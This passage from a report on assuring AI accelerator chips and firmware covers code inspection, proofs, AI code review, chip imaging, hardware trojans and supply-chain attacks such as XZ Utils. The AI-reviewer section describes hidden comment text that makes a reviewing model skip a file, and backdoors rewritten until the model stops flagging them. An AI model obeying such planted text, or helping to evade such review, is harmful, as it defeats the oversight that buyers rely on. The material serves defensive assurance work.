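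At Fagan's rates, four people would need about 760 hours of combined work to inspect 10,000 lines. A million lines would take roughly 40 years of one person's working time. Inspection at this rate is conceivable for a root of trust but would be very expensive for a whole driver, let alone the libraries above it.

The meeting may be the easiest part of an inspection to drop. Lawrence Votta of AT&T Bell Laboratories reported in 1993 that inspectors found only about one fault in twenty because they met, and had already found the rest while reading alone. Slow individual reading probably finds most faults. A certification body could therefore ask laboratories to record how many lines each inspector read per hour, which would at least reveal a rushed review.

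### The tables at Darlington

Even people who read code slowly tend to see what they expect to see. The regulator of the Darlington nuclear plant in Ontario faced this problem in the late 1980s. The plant had two independent systems for shutting down a reactor in an emergency, and both relied on software. The regulator was not satisfied that ordinary reviews and tests had shown the software to be safe, and it consulted David Parnas, a Canadian computer scientist.

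Parnas's method required inspectors to write a table of exactly what each piece of code did before comparing it with what the code was supposed to do. One team turned the written requirements into tables. A second team produced tables from the code alone, so that the intended behaviour could not influence its reading. A third team showed step by step that the two sets of tables matched, and a fourth audited the comparison.

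A simplified table for a pressure alarm might look like this.

| Measured pressure | Shutdown signal |
|---|---|
| Below the lower limit | Off |
| Between the limits | Same as before |
| Above the upper limit | On |

The inspectors check that the rows cover every possible pressure and that no two rows overlap. This table leaves unclear what should happen when the pressure is exactly at the upper limit. Anyone checking the rows has to settle that question, which a reader could easily miss in prose.

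Inspectors found discrepancies between the requirements and the code, and the plant's owner had to deal with them before the regulator would let the reactor run. The regulator also concluded that the software would be too difficult to maintain safely and required the owner to redesign it later. Although the programs had only thousands of lines, estimates of the effort to inspect them run to tens of person-years.

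The method is too expensive for most AI software, but it would suit the code that decides whether an accelerator may start or release a key. It could also expose some backdoors. A team that describes only what the code does is less likely to be fooled by a misleading comment or function name, and any extra condition that unlocks the device must appear in its table. An inspector could still copy a subtle error from the code into the table without understanding what it allows.

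### Static analysis, fuzzing and mathematical proof

Some of this work is too tedious for people to do reliably. In static analysis, a program examines code without running it and applies the same rules to every line, however long the code is. For example, an analyser can follow a number from an outside command through dozens of functions and warn that the firmware uses it as a memory address without checking it first.

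No analyser can give a correct answer about every program, so its designers have to choose between missing some faults and raising false alarms. Most commercial tools do some of both. The Astrée analyser is designed to miss no fault of the types it covers, such as division by zero and access outside an array. In 2003 it showed that 132,000 lines of Airbus flight-control code contained none of these faults. The code followed strict rules that made the analysis much easier, but ordinary device drivers seldom follow such rules. An analyser also cannot determine whether a feature should exist, so it will accept a command that gives the encryption key to anyone who asks, as long as the command is free of coding errors.

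Fuzzing means running the program on enormous numbers of unusual or malformed inputs and watching for crashes and other misbehaviour. Modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and alter it further, so they gradually reach more of the program. Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects had helped to find more than 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025. Each finding comes with an input that triggers the fault, so it is hard for the vendor to dispute.

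Fuzzing only tests the code that its inputs reach. Firmware that rejects anything without a valid signature will stop nearly every random input at the first check, so the inspectors need a build with that check turned off, and they have to examine the check itself by other means. Like other tests, fuzzing is very unlikely to find the secret value that triggers a backdoor, though a person reading the code might immediately notice the line that compares the input with that value.

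A mathematical proof covers every input. The best-known example for system software is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the central program that controls memory and separates other programs). In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave only as a precise specification allows. A program called a proof checker verified every step. Testing and use had already exposed 16 faults in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144.

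The proof rules out whole classes of attack, including those that write beyond a reserved area of memory. Later proofs showed that the kernel can keep programs from altering or reading one another's data, and that on some processors the compiled machine code matches the C code. These results apply to particular versions and configurations.

These proofs also rest on assumptions. The original proof assumes that the processor works as described, that about 600 lines of low-level assembly code and the startup code are correct, and that the specification describes what its users want. It does not cover leaks through timing. Most important for AI, it assumes that no attached device can write to the kernel's memory without going through the kernel, but accelerators routinely read and write a server's memory directly. A separate hardware unit can restrict which addresses they reach, and inspectors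 would then have to check that unit and the code that configures it.

A reasonable standard would require static analysis and fuzzing for all firmware, since they are easy to repeat on every version. It would reserve tables or proof for the smallest critical parts. Human readers could then spend their time on design errors and suspicious features, which the tools handle worst.

### AI reviewers

Language models have started to take over some of that human reading. They can read code and documents together, guess at a flaw, then write and run a test to check the guess. IOActive says the Open Compute Project will make AI-assisted review mandatory in S.A.F.E. from 1 January 2027, with its own experts sorting the findings.

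Automated systems have become better at finding flaws in code very quickly. In August 2025, seven of them examined widely used open-source programs in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. They found most of the flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 that nobody had planted, at an average cost of about $152 per task. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security review. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

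Anthropic said its search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000 for about a thousand runs, which also produced several dozen other findings. That is a few hundred dollars per finding, not including the cost of having people check them. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

Company figures of this kind need outside confirmation, and the people who maintain the software are well placed to give it. Mozilla said in April 2026 that a single release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. For curl, a program that transfers data for an enormous number of devices, a report from the model listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but the maintainers accepted only one and rated it low in severity. The curl code had already been through years of fuzzing and several rounds of AI review,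 so there may have been less to find.

Even when a search costs little, people must spend time checking its false alarms. The curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026, after receiving many plausible but worthless ones written with AI. Anthropic had human experts review 198 of Mythos Preview's reports, and the experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. A laboratory that demands a working demonstration of each flaw can discard most bad reports without much human effort. This works less well for firmware, because a demonstration may need the actual device or an accurate simulation of it.

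Most of the public successes of AI reviewers involve open-source programs in common languages. Accelerator firmware is private and runs on unusual processors, so the model may have seen little code like it. Vendors can make up for some of this unfamiliarity by supplying design documents. There is no good reason to assume that AI reviewers will stay bad at reviewing firmware.

Attackers can use the same models, and they need only one usable flaw, while the vendor has to find and repair every serious one. But the vendor has the source code and can search it before release, so cheap inspection should favour defenders for new products whose makers act on the results. Products already in use are in more danger, because an attacker can compare a repaired version with the old one, work out what changed, and attack every data centre that has not yet updated. Flaws in a chip's permanent startup code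 are worse still, since no update can remove them. Certification should probably require AI review before a chip is manufactured, and again on its updatable firmware whenever much stronger models appear.

The remaining problem is whether to trust the reviewing tool. A vendor that sends its source code to an outside AI service gives that company, and anyone who breaks into it, a way to find the code's weaknesses. Running the model on the laboratory's own machines avoids this, if the model's developer allows it. Text hidden in a comment might cause the model to skip a file. Someone planting a backdoor can also run the same model on the code repeatedly, rewriting the code until the model no longer flags it. If several laboratories use that model, they would all miss the backdoor.

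Laboratories can reduce these risks by using models from different developers, keeping the models' exact instructions secret, and planting known flaws in the code to test the reviewer. They should also have people read the critical parts before seeing the AI's conclusions. Proofs are the main exception to the need for trust, because a small, independent checker can verify them regardless of who or what wrote them. If models make such proofs easy to produce, the bottleneck will be the human work of deciding whether the specification describes the right behavior.

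## Expert inspection of chips and their manufacture

Engineers write the design of a chip as code, so inspectors can read it, analyse it and prove things about it, much as they would with firmware. A factory then turns the design into silicon and metal. Inspectors cannot tell from the code whether the factory followed it, so they have to look inside the chip or watch the factory make it.

### From design code to silicon

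Designers first use a language made for hardware to describe how the chip moves and processes data. Design software converts this code into a netlist, which lists the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. Other software arranges the gates and wires into a layout, a drawing of every layer of the chip. Most of the layout consists of standard cells, small ready-made circuits from a library that the factory supplies. The factory uses the layout to make masks, which work like stencils for printing the chip layer by layer. The chip is then packaged and tested, which can give as many as ten other parties access to it, according to Flashbots' *ZTEE*, a study of supply chains for secure chips.

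| Stage | What inspectors can check | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Design code | Its logic, by reading, testing and proof | Blocks that other companies supply without their source code |
| Netlist | Whether it does the same as the code, using software that compares them mathematically | A flaw that was already in the code |
| Layout | Whether its gates and wires match the netlist | Changes after the file leaves the designer |
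| Masks and wafers | Whether the masks match the layout and the factory follows its procedures | Changes too small to see, or made when nobody is watching |
| Finished chip | Whether images of it match the layout | Changes that leave no visible trace, and anything in the chips they did not examine |
| Packaging and delivery | Whether the package holds the expected parts | A convincing substitute |

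Secrecy makes several of these checks difficult. A chip designer often licenses parts such as the memory controller from other companies and may have no right to show them to anyone. Factories also keep their cell libraries and manufacturing rules confidential, so a designer who uses them cannot publish the layout. The most advanced process with open rules that Flashbots found was at 130 nanometres, while the best factories were at about 2 nanometres. (These figures are now mostly names for generations of technology, with smaller numbers meaning denser circuits.) The public therefore cannot check the layout of a leading accelerator. A laboratory could if the designer, its suppliers and the factory all signed confidentiality agreements. A standard should require those agreements before the inspection starts.

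The layout matters because inspectors need something to compare the chip with. Without it, they could compare chips with one another and look for any that differ, but this fails if every chip contains the same trojan.

Physical inspection cannot detect some dangers. If a company generates a chip's secret key on its own computer and then writes it into the chip, it can keep a copy. Anyone who holds that copy can forge the chip's attestations, and examining the chip under a microscope will not reveal that the copy exists. Flashbots recommends that the chip generate its own key, so that the key's security depends on circuitry that inspectors can examine.

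### Ways to see inside a finished chip

The established way to inspect a chip is to take it apart, which destroys it. Technicians remove material by grinding, polishing or chemical etching, then photograph the exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope, which uses a beam of electrons instead of light. They may have to repeat this for many layers. The images can show single transistors even on the newest chips. A good microscope costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

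X-ray ptychography can produce images nearly as fine without slicing the chip. A narrow X-ray beam scans overlapping spots, a detector records how each spot scatters the rays, and a computer calculates what structure would have produced those patterns. Repeating the scan from many angles gives a three-dimensional image. Until recently the method could resolve details no smaller than about 15 nanometres, which is too coarse for the smallest transistors. In 2024 researchers resolved 4-nanometre details in a commercial chip made with a 7-nanometre process. Collecting the data took 40 hours, which better X-ray sources could in theory cut to one hour, according to Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*.

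The sample was tiny, though. The new technique records about 14,000 points a second, so it takes 40 hours to scan a block roughly 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) on each side. The largest piece of silicon a factory can print in one go measures about 800 square millimetres. Even if each block took only one hour, scanning a layer 5 microns deep across all of it would take more than 3,000 years. Coarser images are much quicker, and inspectors could use the finest ones only on a few suspicious places.

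Ptychography also needs a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, and few of these exist. "Non-destructive" imaging does not always leave the customer with a working chip. In *BeST* (2026), researchers at a synchrotron in Hamburg exposed the silicon of an ordinary 40-nanometre microcontroller and thinned it from the back before scanning it. Commercial X-ray machines fit in a laboratory and can leave the chip intact, but *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) gives their typical resolution as between 300 nanometres and 1 micron. X-raying AI accelerators before use, as the SL5 draft requires, could therefore reveal an extra or missing component, but not a changed gate.

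The cheapest method uses infrared light, which passes through silicon. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) removed the infrared filter from consumer cameras and shone infrared lamps on the backs of chips already soldered to their circuit boards. The light reflected off the chips' lowest layers of metal. This did not damage the chips or require sending them away. However, each pixel covered between 1.1 and 1.9 microns, which is more than the height of a logic gate on a 28-nanometre chip (about 0.8 microns). The method also works only if the package leaves the back of the silicon exposed.

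Infrared images can still show how many memory blocks a chip has and roughly how large they are. Huang would combine these images with a self-test in which the chip computes a result that depends on much of its circuitry. A trojan could supply the right answer, but this would take extra circuits, and a well-designed test could make those circuits large enough for the camera to see. The method is promising for a small root of trust whose designer plans for it, though so far it has been argued for more than tested.

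| Method | Finest detail | Equipment | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayering and electron microscope | A few nanometres | Microscope and a laboratory for preparing chips | No |
| X-ray ptychography | 4 nanometres, in a tiny sample | Synchrotron | Sometimes, depending on the preparation |
| Laboratory X-ray | About 300 nanometres to 1 micron | Commercial machine | Yes |
| Infrared through the back | About 1.1 to 1.9 microns per pixel | Modified camera and infrared lamps | Yes, on its circuit board |

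### The Red Team vs. Blue Team experiment

The best public test of the electron-microscope method is an experiment by Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They used four real chips from 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. A red team created differences between the chips and their layouts, and a blue team had to find them without knowing where they were.

The red team could not alter chips that already existed, so it altered their layouts. This was a reasonable substitute for tampering at the factory, because the blue team only had to find where a chip and its layout differed. The red team made ten changes at random positions in each layout. Four were equivalent to adding a logic cell to the chip where the layout had only filler, and six were equivalent to replacing one logic cell in the chip with another.

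The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back until it reached the lowest layer, where the cells are. It took thousands of microscope images, joined them and lined them up with the layout. It then used software to detect logic cells where there should have been filler, and to compare every other cell with a reference image of its type.

| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
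|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, using software that needed only a few hours per chip. The software raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to check. Debris or dust affected 161 cells. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that a single speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip, and suggests working in a clean room with a microscope designed for chips.

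This result is impressive, but an accelerator would be much harder to inspect. The examined area of the 28-nanometre chip was just under one square millimetre. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to examine an 800-square-millimetre accelerator, and the finer features of a modern chip would slow it down further. If a chip had a billion cells and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, people would have to check about 245,000 false alarms. Faster microscopes and better software would help a lot with both problems.

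Better microscopes may not help against a clever attacker, who would not replace cells at random. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images with a new method that compares the positions of the metal contacts in each cell. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed, but it also raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip.

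They then looked for cells that an attacker could swap without changing the image. The 28-nanometre library contained five pairs of cells with different functions but matching contacts, and the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each. Most of these pairs produce opposite outputs from the same inputs, so a swap can reverse the result. In theory, a handful of swaps was enough to disable a processor's protection against unauthorised programs.

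Dorschel and colleagues expect smaller processes to have more of these lookalike cells. They also found that designers can counter the problem by not using them. An attacker can still insert one, but it will no longer resemble the cell it replaces. Avoiding nine cell types in a 28-nanometre processor design increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. A standard could easily require designers to check the cell library for lookalikes before they start, and to show that they avoided them.

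### Trojans in the doping

An attacker inside the factory can also sabotage a chip without moving any cell or wire. Transistors work because the factory adds small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. Changing the type of dopant in part of a transistor can permanently fix the transistor's output. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes trojans of this kind that leave the metal, the transistor gates and the outlines of the active silicon unchanged.

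One proposed trojan targeted the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which produces secret keys. It would fix most of the generator's internal bits, so that the output depended on only 32 random bits. An attacker could then try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible combinations. The output still passed NIST's standard statistical tests for randomness. The chip would also pass its built-in self-test, because an attacker can choose the fixed bits so that the test's checksum stays the same.

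In another example, two gates in the altered chip use a different amount of power, which leaks the key to someone who knows what to measure. The chip still computes everything correctly, so ordinary testing would never find this trojan.

Becker and colleagues thought that such doping changes would be extremely difficult to see. A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues saw them (*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, 2014). They removed the layers of a test chip down to the contacts that connect the transistors to the wires. Under an electron microscope, the contacts differed in brightness depending on the doping of the silicon beneath them, because the doping affects how charge from the beam drains away. The team could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon. In 2023, Huang still listed electron microscopy among the methods that would miss doping changes,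 which seems too pessimistic.

However, photographing the contact layer can take up to 16 times as many images as photographing a metal layer. Inspectors could perhaps do this for a random number generator and the circuits around a key, but hardly for a whole accelerator.

It is unclear how often anyone attempts such attacks. When Becker and colleagues presented their work, all known hardware trojans were academic examples. That is weak evidence of safety, because few people were taking chips apart to look for real ones. Becker and colleagues suspected that an attacker would struggle most with understanding the design and its tests well enough to choose a useful place for the change.

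### What a destroyed chip proves about the others

Inspectors can learn a great deal about an accelerator by taking it apart, but that chip will never be used. Even if they find no flaws in it, to conclude anything about the chips in the data centre they have to assume that those chips are the same.

After an expert reviews a program, every user can confirm that their own copy is identical by computing a short fingerprint of it, called a hash. *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, an essay on Huang's blog bunniestudios, points out that hardware has no such fingerprint. Even if a vendor published every mask, buyers would have no practical way to confirm that their chip matched without destroying it. A chip that survives inspection at a synchrotron still has to travel back to its owner, and someone could swap it on the way.

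Chips with identical labels can differ inside. When a batch of Huang's products failed, he dissolved the casings of memory cards sold as the same 2-gigabyte Kingston model and found several different constructions.

Inspectors therefore have to rely on random sampling, like the buyers in the SL5 draft. If 1% of the chips in a batch have been altered, inspectors need to sample about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Each chip they pick has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that *n* chips are all clean is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 299. The required sample is almost the same size whether the batch has 50,000 chips or 5 million.

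An attacker with one particular target would alter far fewer chips. Suppose 10 chips in a shipment of 100,000 are altered. If inspectors examine a quarter of the shipment, the chance that all ten are among the chips they leave alone is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 5.6%. To lower that chance to 5%, they have to examine about 25,900 chips. With a destructive method, they would destroy more than a quarter of the shipment to become fairly confident about the rest.

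If inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, the number they need to examine rises from 299 to 598. Inspectors could examine every chip in the batch and find nothing if the attacker used a pair of lookalike cells.

Inspectors can examine fewer chips when the alteration is in a mask, because the mask prints it repeatedly. A large accelerator die can fill the whole mask, in which case every die printed with it will have the same trojan and one careful inspection could be enough. A mask for a small chip, such as a separate security controller, holds perhaps a hundred copies. An attacker could alter just one of them, which would produce the 1% case. Inspectors should ask how many copies are on the mask and examine a chip from each position.

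They should also draw the sample from the buyer's delivery after it arrives. If the vendor chooses the chips, or knows in advance which ones the laboratory will get, the calculation is meaningless.

Electrical measurements might let inspectors assess more chips than they take apart. Inspectors could record the power use and timing of every chip, take a few apart, and treat the remaining chips with matching measurements as probably the same. This works well for large trojans, but even chips without trojans differ slightly from one another, and a small trojan's effect can be hard to distinguish from that variation.

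### Watching the factory

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, concluded that "Trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication". It reasoned that neither electrical tests nor taking chips apart could reliably reveal an alteration, so the military had to be able to trust the factory. Puschner and colleagues' results weaken this argument for older processes, where inspectors now find most changes, but the sampling problem has not improved.

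The United States started its Trusted Foundry programme in 2003. The programme is now part of a wider scheme that accredits suppliers for sensitive military chips and aims to control every step tightly. *Trusted Chips*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that the scheme had 82 accredited suppliers in early 2024, of which 16 could manufacture chips. The scheme suits buyers who need few chips and will pay extra for them. Accreditation reduces the number of people who could tamper with a chip, but it still relies on trusting those who remain, and a buyer outside the US government has little reason to accept the accreditation.

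Split manufacturing reduces the risk of using an untrusted factory. That factory makes the transistors and the lowest wires, and a second, trusted factory adds the upper wires that connect them. The first factory doesn't know how the gates fit together, so it is hard for it to tell which one to sabotage. In 2013, researchers at the University of Waterloo proposed a version that hides enough wires to make each gate look the same as several others. But design software places connected gates close together to save space, which lets an attacker guess many of the missing wires. Spreading connected gates out makes guessing harder, but it also makes the chip larger and slower. The trusted factory must also be able to continue the first factory's work very precisely.

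The Trustless Computing Certification Body, the proposed organisation behind the principles for deciding what is critical, would send witnesses to the factory. Under the plan in its *TCCB Fab*, technicians and trained citizens chosen at random would watch the critical steps in person. The plan lists five citizens and two technicians in one place, but at least three technicians per shift, five randomly chosen users and four elected users in another. The factory would make the whole order in one continuous batch over days or weeks. The witnesses would work around the clock with their own sensors and cameras and publish a complete record.

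Choosing the citizen witnesses at random is a good idea, because an attacker cannot bribe them months ahead without knowing who they will be. It is less clear what they would see, since wafers travel between machines in closed containers and an engineer can swap a cell in a computer file without touching anything in the factory. The citizens could confirm that nobody opened a cabinet or replaced a mask, but the technicians would have to judge whether the file and the machine settings were right. Trustless Computing Certification Body says the scheme would give more assurance than the Trusted Foundry programme at much lower cost, but it offers no trial to support this.

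### Leading-edge accelerators and advanced packaging

None of these arrangements fits a leading-edge accelerator well. TCCB Fab chooses older European factories with simpler processes, so it could cover a security controller or a simple processor, but not a chip as complex as NVIDIA's Rubin. The Trustless Computing Certification Body counts around 800 process steps even in a small factory. A factory for accelerators produces continuously for several competing customers, who would object to cameras and visitors near their designs. Splitting production between two factories would require a second company able to finish TSMC's wafers, and TSMC would have to accept blame for faults it could not trace.

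Designers can make tampering harder by leaving an attacker little room in the layout. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* tested this in a competition on a 7-nanometre process. Four teams with 23 designers in total strengthened their layouts, and three experts tried to insert trojans. Even the best layouts had some weaknesses that the experts could exploit, so strengthening layouts is worthwhile but doesn't remove the need for inspection.

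Advanced packaging adds more places to hide something. A modern accelerator combines several pieces of silicon, made by different companies, in one package. Stacks of memory sit next to the processor, and a base underneath connects them. Inspectors can use an infrared camera to look through the exposed back of the processor, but they can see only the top layer of each memory stack. The newest manufacturing processes also put power wiring on the back of the processor, which blocks the view.

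The connecting base may be the easiest piece to inspect. Its wires are much thicker than the processor's, so laboratory X-ray machines have a better chance of checking them. If the design contains only wires, any transistor in the base is a sign of tampering.

The most realistic programme for an accelerator is probably for inspectors to check the design code and layout in full, confirm that the file in the factory is the one they checked, and then take apart a small random sample of chips. They would closely image only the critical regions, such as the root of trust and the random number generator. At the speed of the 28-nanometre experiment, imaging one square millimetre takes about a day and a half. They would examine the rest of the die in less detail. A trojan there might still reach the root of trust through shared wires or power, so the designers would have to show that the critical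 regions are properly isolated.

### Judging chips by country of origin

Because inspection is difficult, many governments prefer to judge a chip by where it comes from. CSIS argues against a general "trusted chip" label based on origin. Such a label mixes several aims, including cybersecurity, export control and protection from subsidised competitors, and a rule that serves one aim may do little for another. A product's origin is also hard to determine. One large American electronics company lists 200 suppliers with 600 sites around the world. When TSMC's factory in Arizona made its first wafers for NVIDIA's Blackwell in 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

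Factories in friendly countries can also have dishonest employees. Dorschel and colleagues note that one person with access to the layout files could make the swaps they describe alone. According to Trustless Computing Certification Body, building a factory at home leaves the problem of overseeing it "almost completely intact". Honest design mistakes can also happen in any country.

Nationality still affects who can give the factory orders. A state can compel a company on its territory to cooperate and keep quiet about it, and can protect those who do the work. When inspectors cannot rule out a trojan, the chance that somebody tried to insert one becomes important. CSIS accepts this for critical systems, where it considers lists of approved and excluded suppliers effective. It mentions the European Union's measures for 5G networks and a US law, Section 5949, that restricts federal purchases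 of products containing chips from certain Chinese companies.

I think the reply succeeds for a buyer who knows which state it fears.

Making chips on friendly territory helps much less with a standard that rival states are supposed to share, because no factory is on friendly territory for all of them. A standards body could instead require the laboratory to establish who controls each factory and who could order it to change a chip, and to inspect more samples where the risk is higher. Reassuring findings should not reduce the inspection below the normal minimum.

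## Tying the inspected version to the machine in use

Even a careful laboratory inspection of an accelerator's firmware does little for the buyer if the accelerator runs different firmware. After the inspection, programmers change the source code, a build server turns it into a program file, the vendor signs and publishes the file, and the data centre installs it. The table shows these steps for one update.

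| Step | What someone could swap | Control | What the buyer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer changes the source code | Harmful code for good code | A second person reviews the change | The reviewer's skill and honesty |
| A build server makes the program file | A file that does not match the code | Reproducible build | The compiler and other build tools |
| The vendor sends out the file | An altered file | Digital signature | Everyone who can use the signing key |
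| The vendor publishes the release | A special version for one customer | Public log | That somebody checks the log |
| The accelerator starts | Unsigned firmware in its storage | Secure boot | The root of trust |
| The owner checks the accelerator | Different firmware, or a different device | Attestation | The chip, its key and the list of correct values |

### From source code to program file

Programmers record each change to source code as a commit, and on careful projects a second person approves it. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a 2003 attempt to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel. The attacker added two lines with "=" where a reader would expect "==", so a line that seemed to compare two values would change one of them. The project's tools flagged the discrepancy immediately, and the developers who looked at it soon recognised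 it as an attack.

Reviewing commits does not help if the build server adds something afterwards. A laboratory can check for this by building the firmware from the code it inspected and comparing the result with the vendor's file. This only works if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone can turn the same source code into an identical file. Most builds are not reproducible without some effort, because build tools tend to put the time, the folder or the user's name into the file. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler (2023)*, two program files made from the same code differed by six bytes because the source files had different names.

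The vendor has to tell the laboratory exactly which tools and settings it used to build the software, so that the laboratory can build its own copy from the source code and compare it with the vendor's. The laboratory doesn't have the vendor's signing key, so it compares everything except the signature. British inspectors could not match Huawei's products to their source code, which weakened the conclusions they had drawn from reading it.

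If a vendor cannot make its builds reproducible, an outside organisation can build the firmware and sign a record of how it did so. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) gives the example of Oak, a Google project that runs its builder both on Google's cloud and on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Using an outside builder is easier than making builds reproducible, but everyone then has to trust the builder.

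### Thompson's compiler attack

A reproducible build can also reproduce a backdoor. A compiler turns source code into a program file, and developers often use one version of a compiler to compile the next. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained how to exploit this in his 1983 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Thompson changed a compiler in two ways. When it compiled the login program, it added a secret password. When it compiled its own source code, it added both changes again. After he compiled and installed this version, he could delete the changes from the source code. Anyone who then used the installed compiler to compile the clean source would get another compiler with the backdoor, and reading the source would not reveal it. Two laboratories that used this compiler would get identical files, so comparing them would not reveal the backdoor either.

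*Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* describes running Thompson's original code, which he had kept and provided. It was only 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. In the 1970s another group at Bell Labs installed a version of the compiler without knowing about the backdoor, and became suspicious because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself. Criminals have since used similar methods. A virus discovered in 2009 infected compilers for the Delphi language, which then infected every program they compiled.

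Diverse double-compiling checks a suspect compiler, A, with a second, independent compiler, T.

1. Use T to compile A's source code. The result, A1, will differ from A as a file, but it should behave the same way.
2. Use A1 to compile the same source code again. Call the result A2.
3. Compare A2 with A. If A really came from that source code, the two files should be identical.

If A has a hidden backdoor, A2 will lack it and the files will differ, unless T has the same backdoor. T can be slow and crude, as long as it compiles A's source code correctly. Wheeler proved formally that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and very widely used, and a Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor, which the method exposed.

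A difference could come from an attack or from an ordinary compiler defect. A match shows only that compiler A corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to inspect that code. For accelerators, finding a second compiler, T, may be the harder problem, because a vendor that designs an unusual processor may have the only compiler for it. A standard could require such vendors to support a second compiler, even a very slow one.

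### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. According to bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor*, someone using the name Jia Tan spent nearly two years making useful contributions and gaining the project's trust before adding a backdoor. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two affected releases to late February and 9 March 2024.

Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the attacker had split the backdoor in two. Most of it was in the project's public code repository, in compressed files that looked like test data. The instructions for unpacking it and adding it to the program were only in the release archives, the bundles of source code that Linux distributors download and build.

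Code review failed because the attacker was a trusted maintainer and reviewers could not simply read a compressed test file. Signatures could not help because the attacker was entitled to publish releases. Even a perfectly reproducible build would have reproduced the backdoor, because the distributor would have started from the bad archive. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra instructions, but archives often contained files missing from the repository, so a difference alone was not suspicious.

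The build also added the backdoor only under certain conditions. One condition was that the build was producing a package for a Debian-type or RPM-type Linux system, which Freund thought was probably meant to hinder investigators. An inspector who compiled the same archive in the ordinary way could have got a program without the backdoor. Laboratories should therefore follow the vendor's build procedure exactly and examine the resulting file as well as the source.

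Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because remote logins on his test systems were using too much processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory, and the attacker tried to prevent these errors in the second release. Few Linux distributors had adopted either release, and most of those had put it only in pre-release versions. It was lucky for everyone else that the backdoor slowed logins and that Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, investigated the half-second delay.

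### Component inventories and build records

The backdoor in XZ, a compression library, attacked OpenSSH, the usual program for remote logins on Linux. OpenSSH does not use XZ directly, but some distributors had modified OpenSSH to work with another component that used XZ. Few administrators would have known that their login program depended on a compression library.

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is meant to record such dependencies by listing a product's components with their versions, suppliers and often hashes. An SBOM for OpenSSH as its developers publish it would not have listed XZ, so the useful SBOM is the one for the finished product. After Freund's announcement, an organisation with good inventories could have searched them for the two bad versions within minutes. Before the announcement, the same inventories would have correctly listed XZ 5.6.1, but nobody would have been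 alarmed to see it there.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is a Linux Foundation framework that covers how a program was built. Version 1.0 has three build levels above zero. At Level 1, the producer supplies a record of the source, tools and steps used. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs that record. At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the people and programs that run the builds. An earlier version had a fourth level, which required two people to review every change.

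A certification body should require both an SBOM and a SLSA level, because they help a buyer connect the delivered file with the inspected code. It should not count them as inspection, because neither is evidence that the code is good. A careless programmer's firmware can have a complete inventory and a Level 3 build.

Records also help only if someone checks them. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets programs use AI models from many companies, and developers download it about 23 million times a week. In October 2026 an attacker used the accounts of three of its engineers to publish a malicious version that stole passwords and keys. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attacker changed the release process with one account, approved the release with another, and deleted records with the third. A build record listed a source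 repository whose name differed from the real one by a single hyphen. Users' installation tools could have rejected the release automatically if they had compared that name with the correct one.

A malicious version of LiteLLM was on the main public repository for Python packages for less than two hours, but users downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The company traced the attack to a key it had exposed by mistake in May. It had removed the file containing the key but had not cancelled the key.

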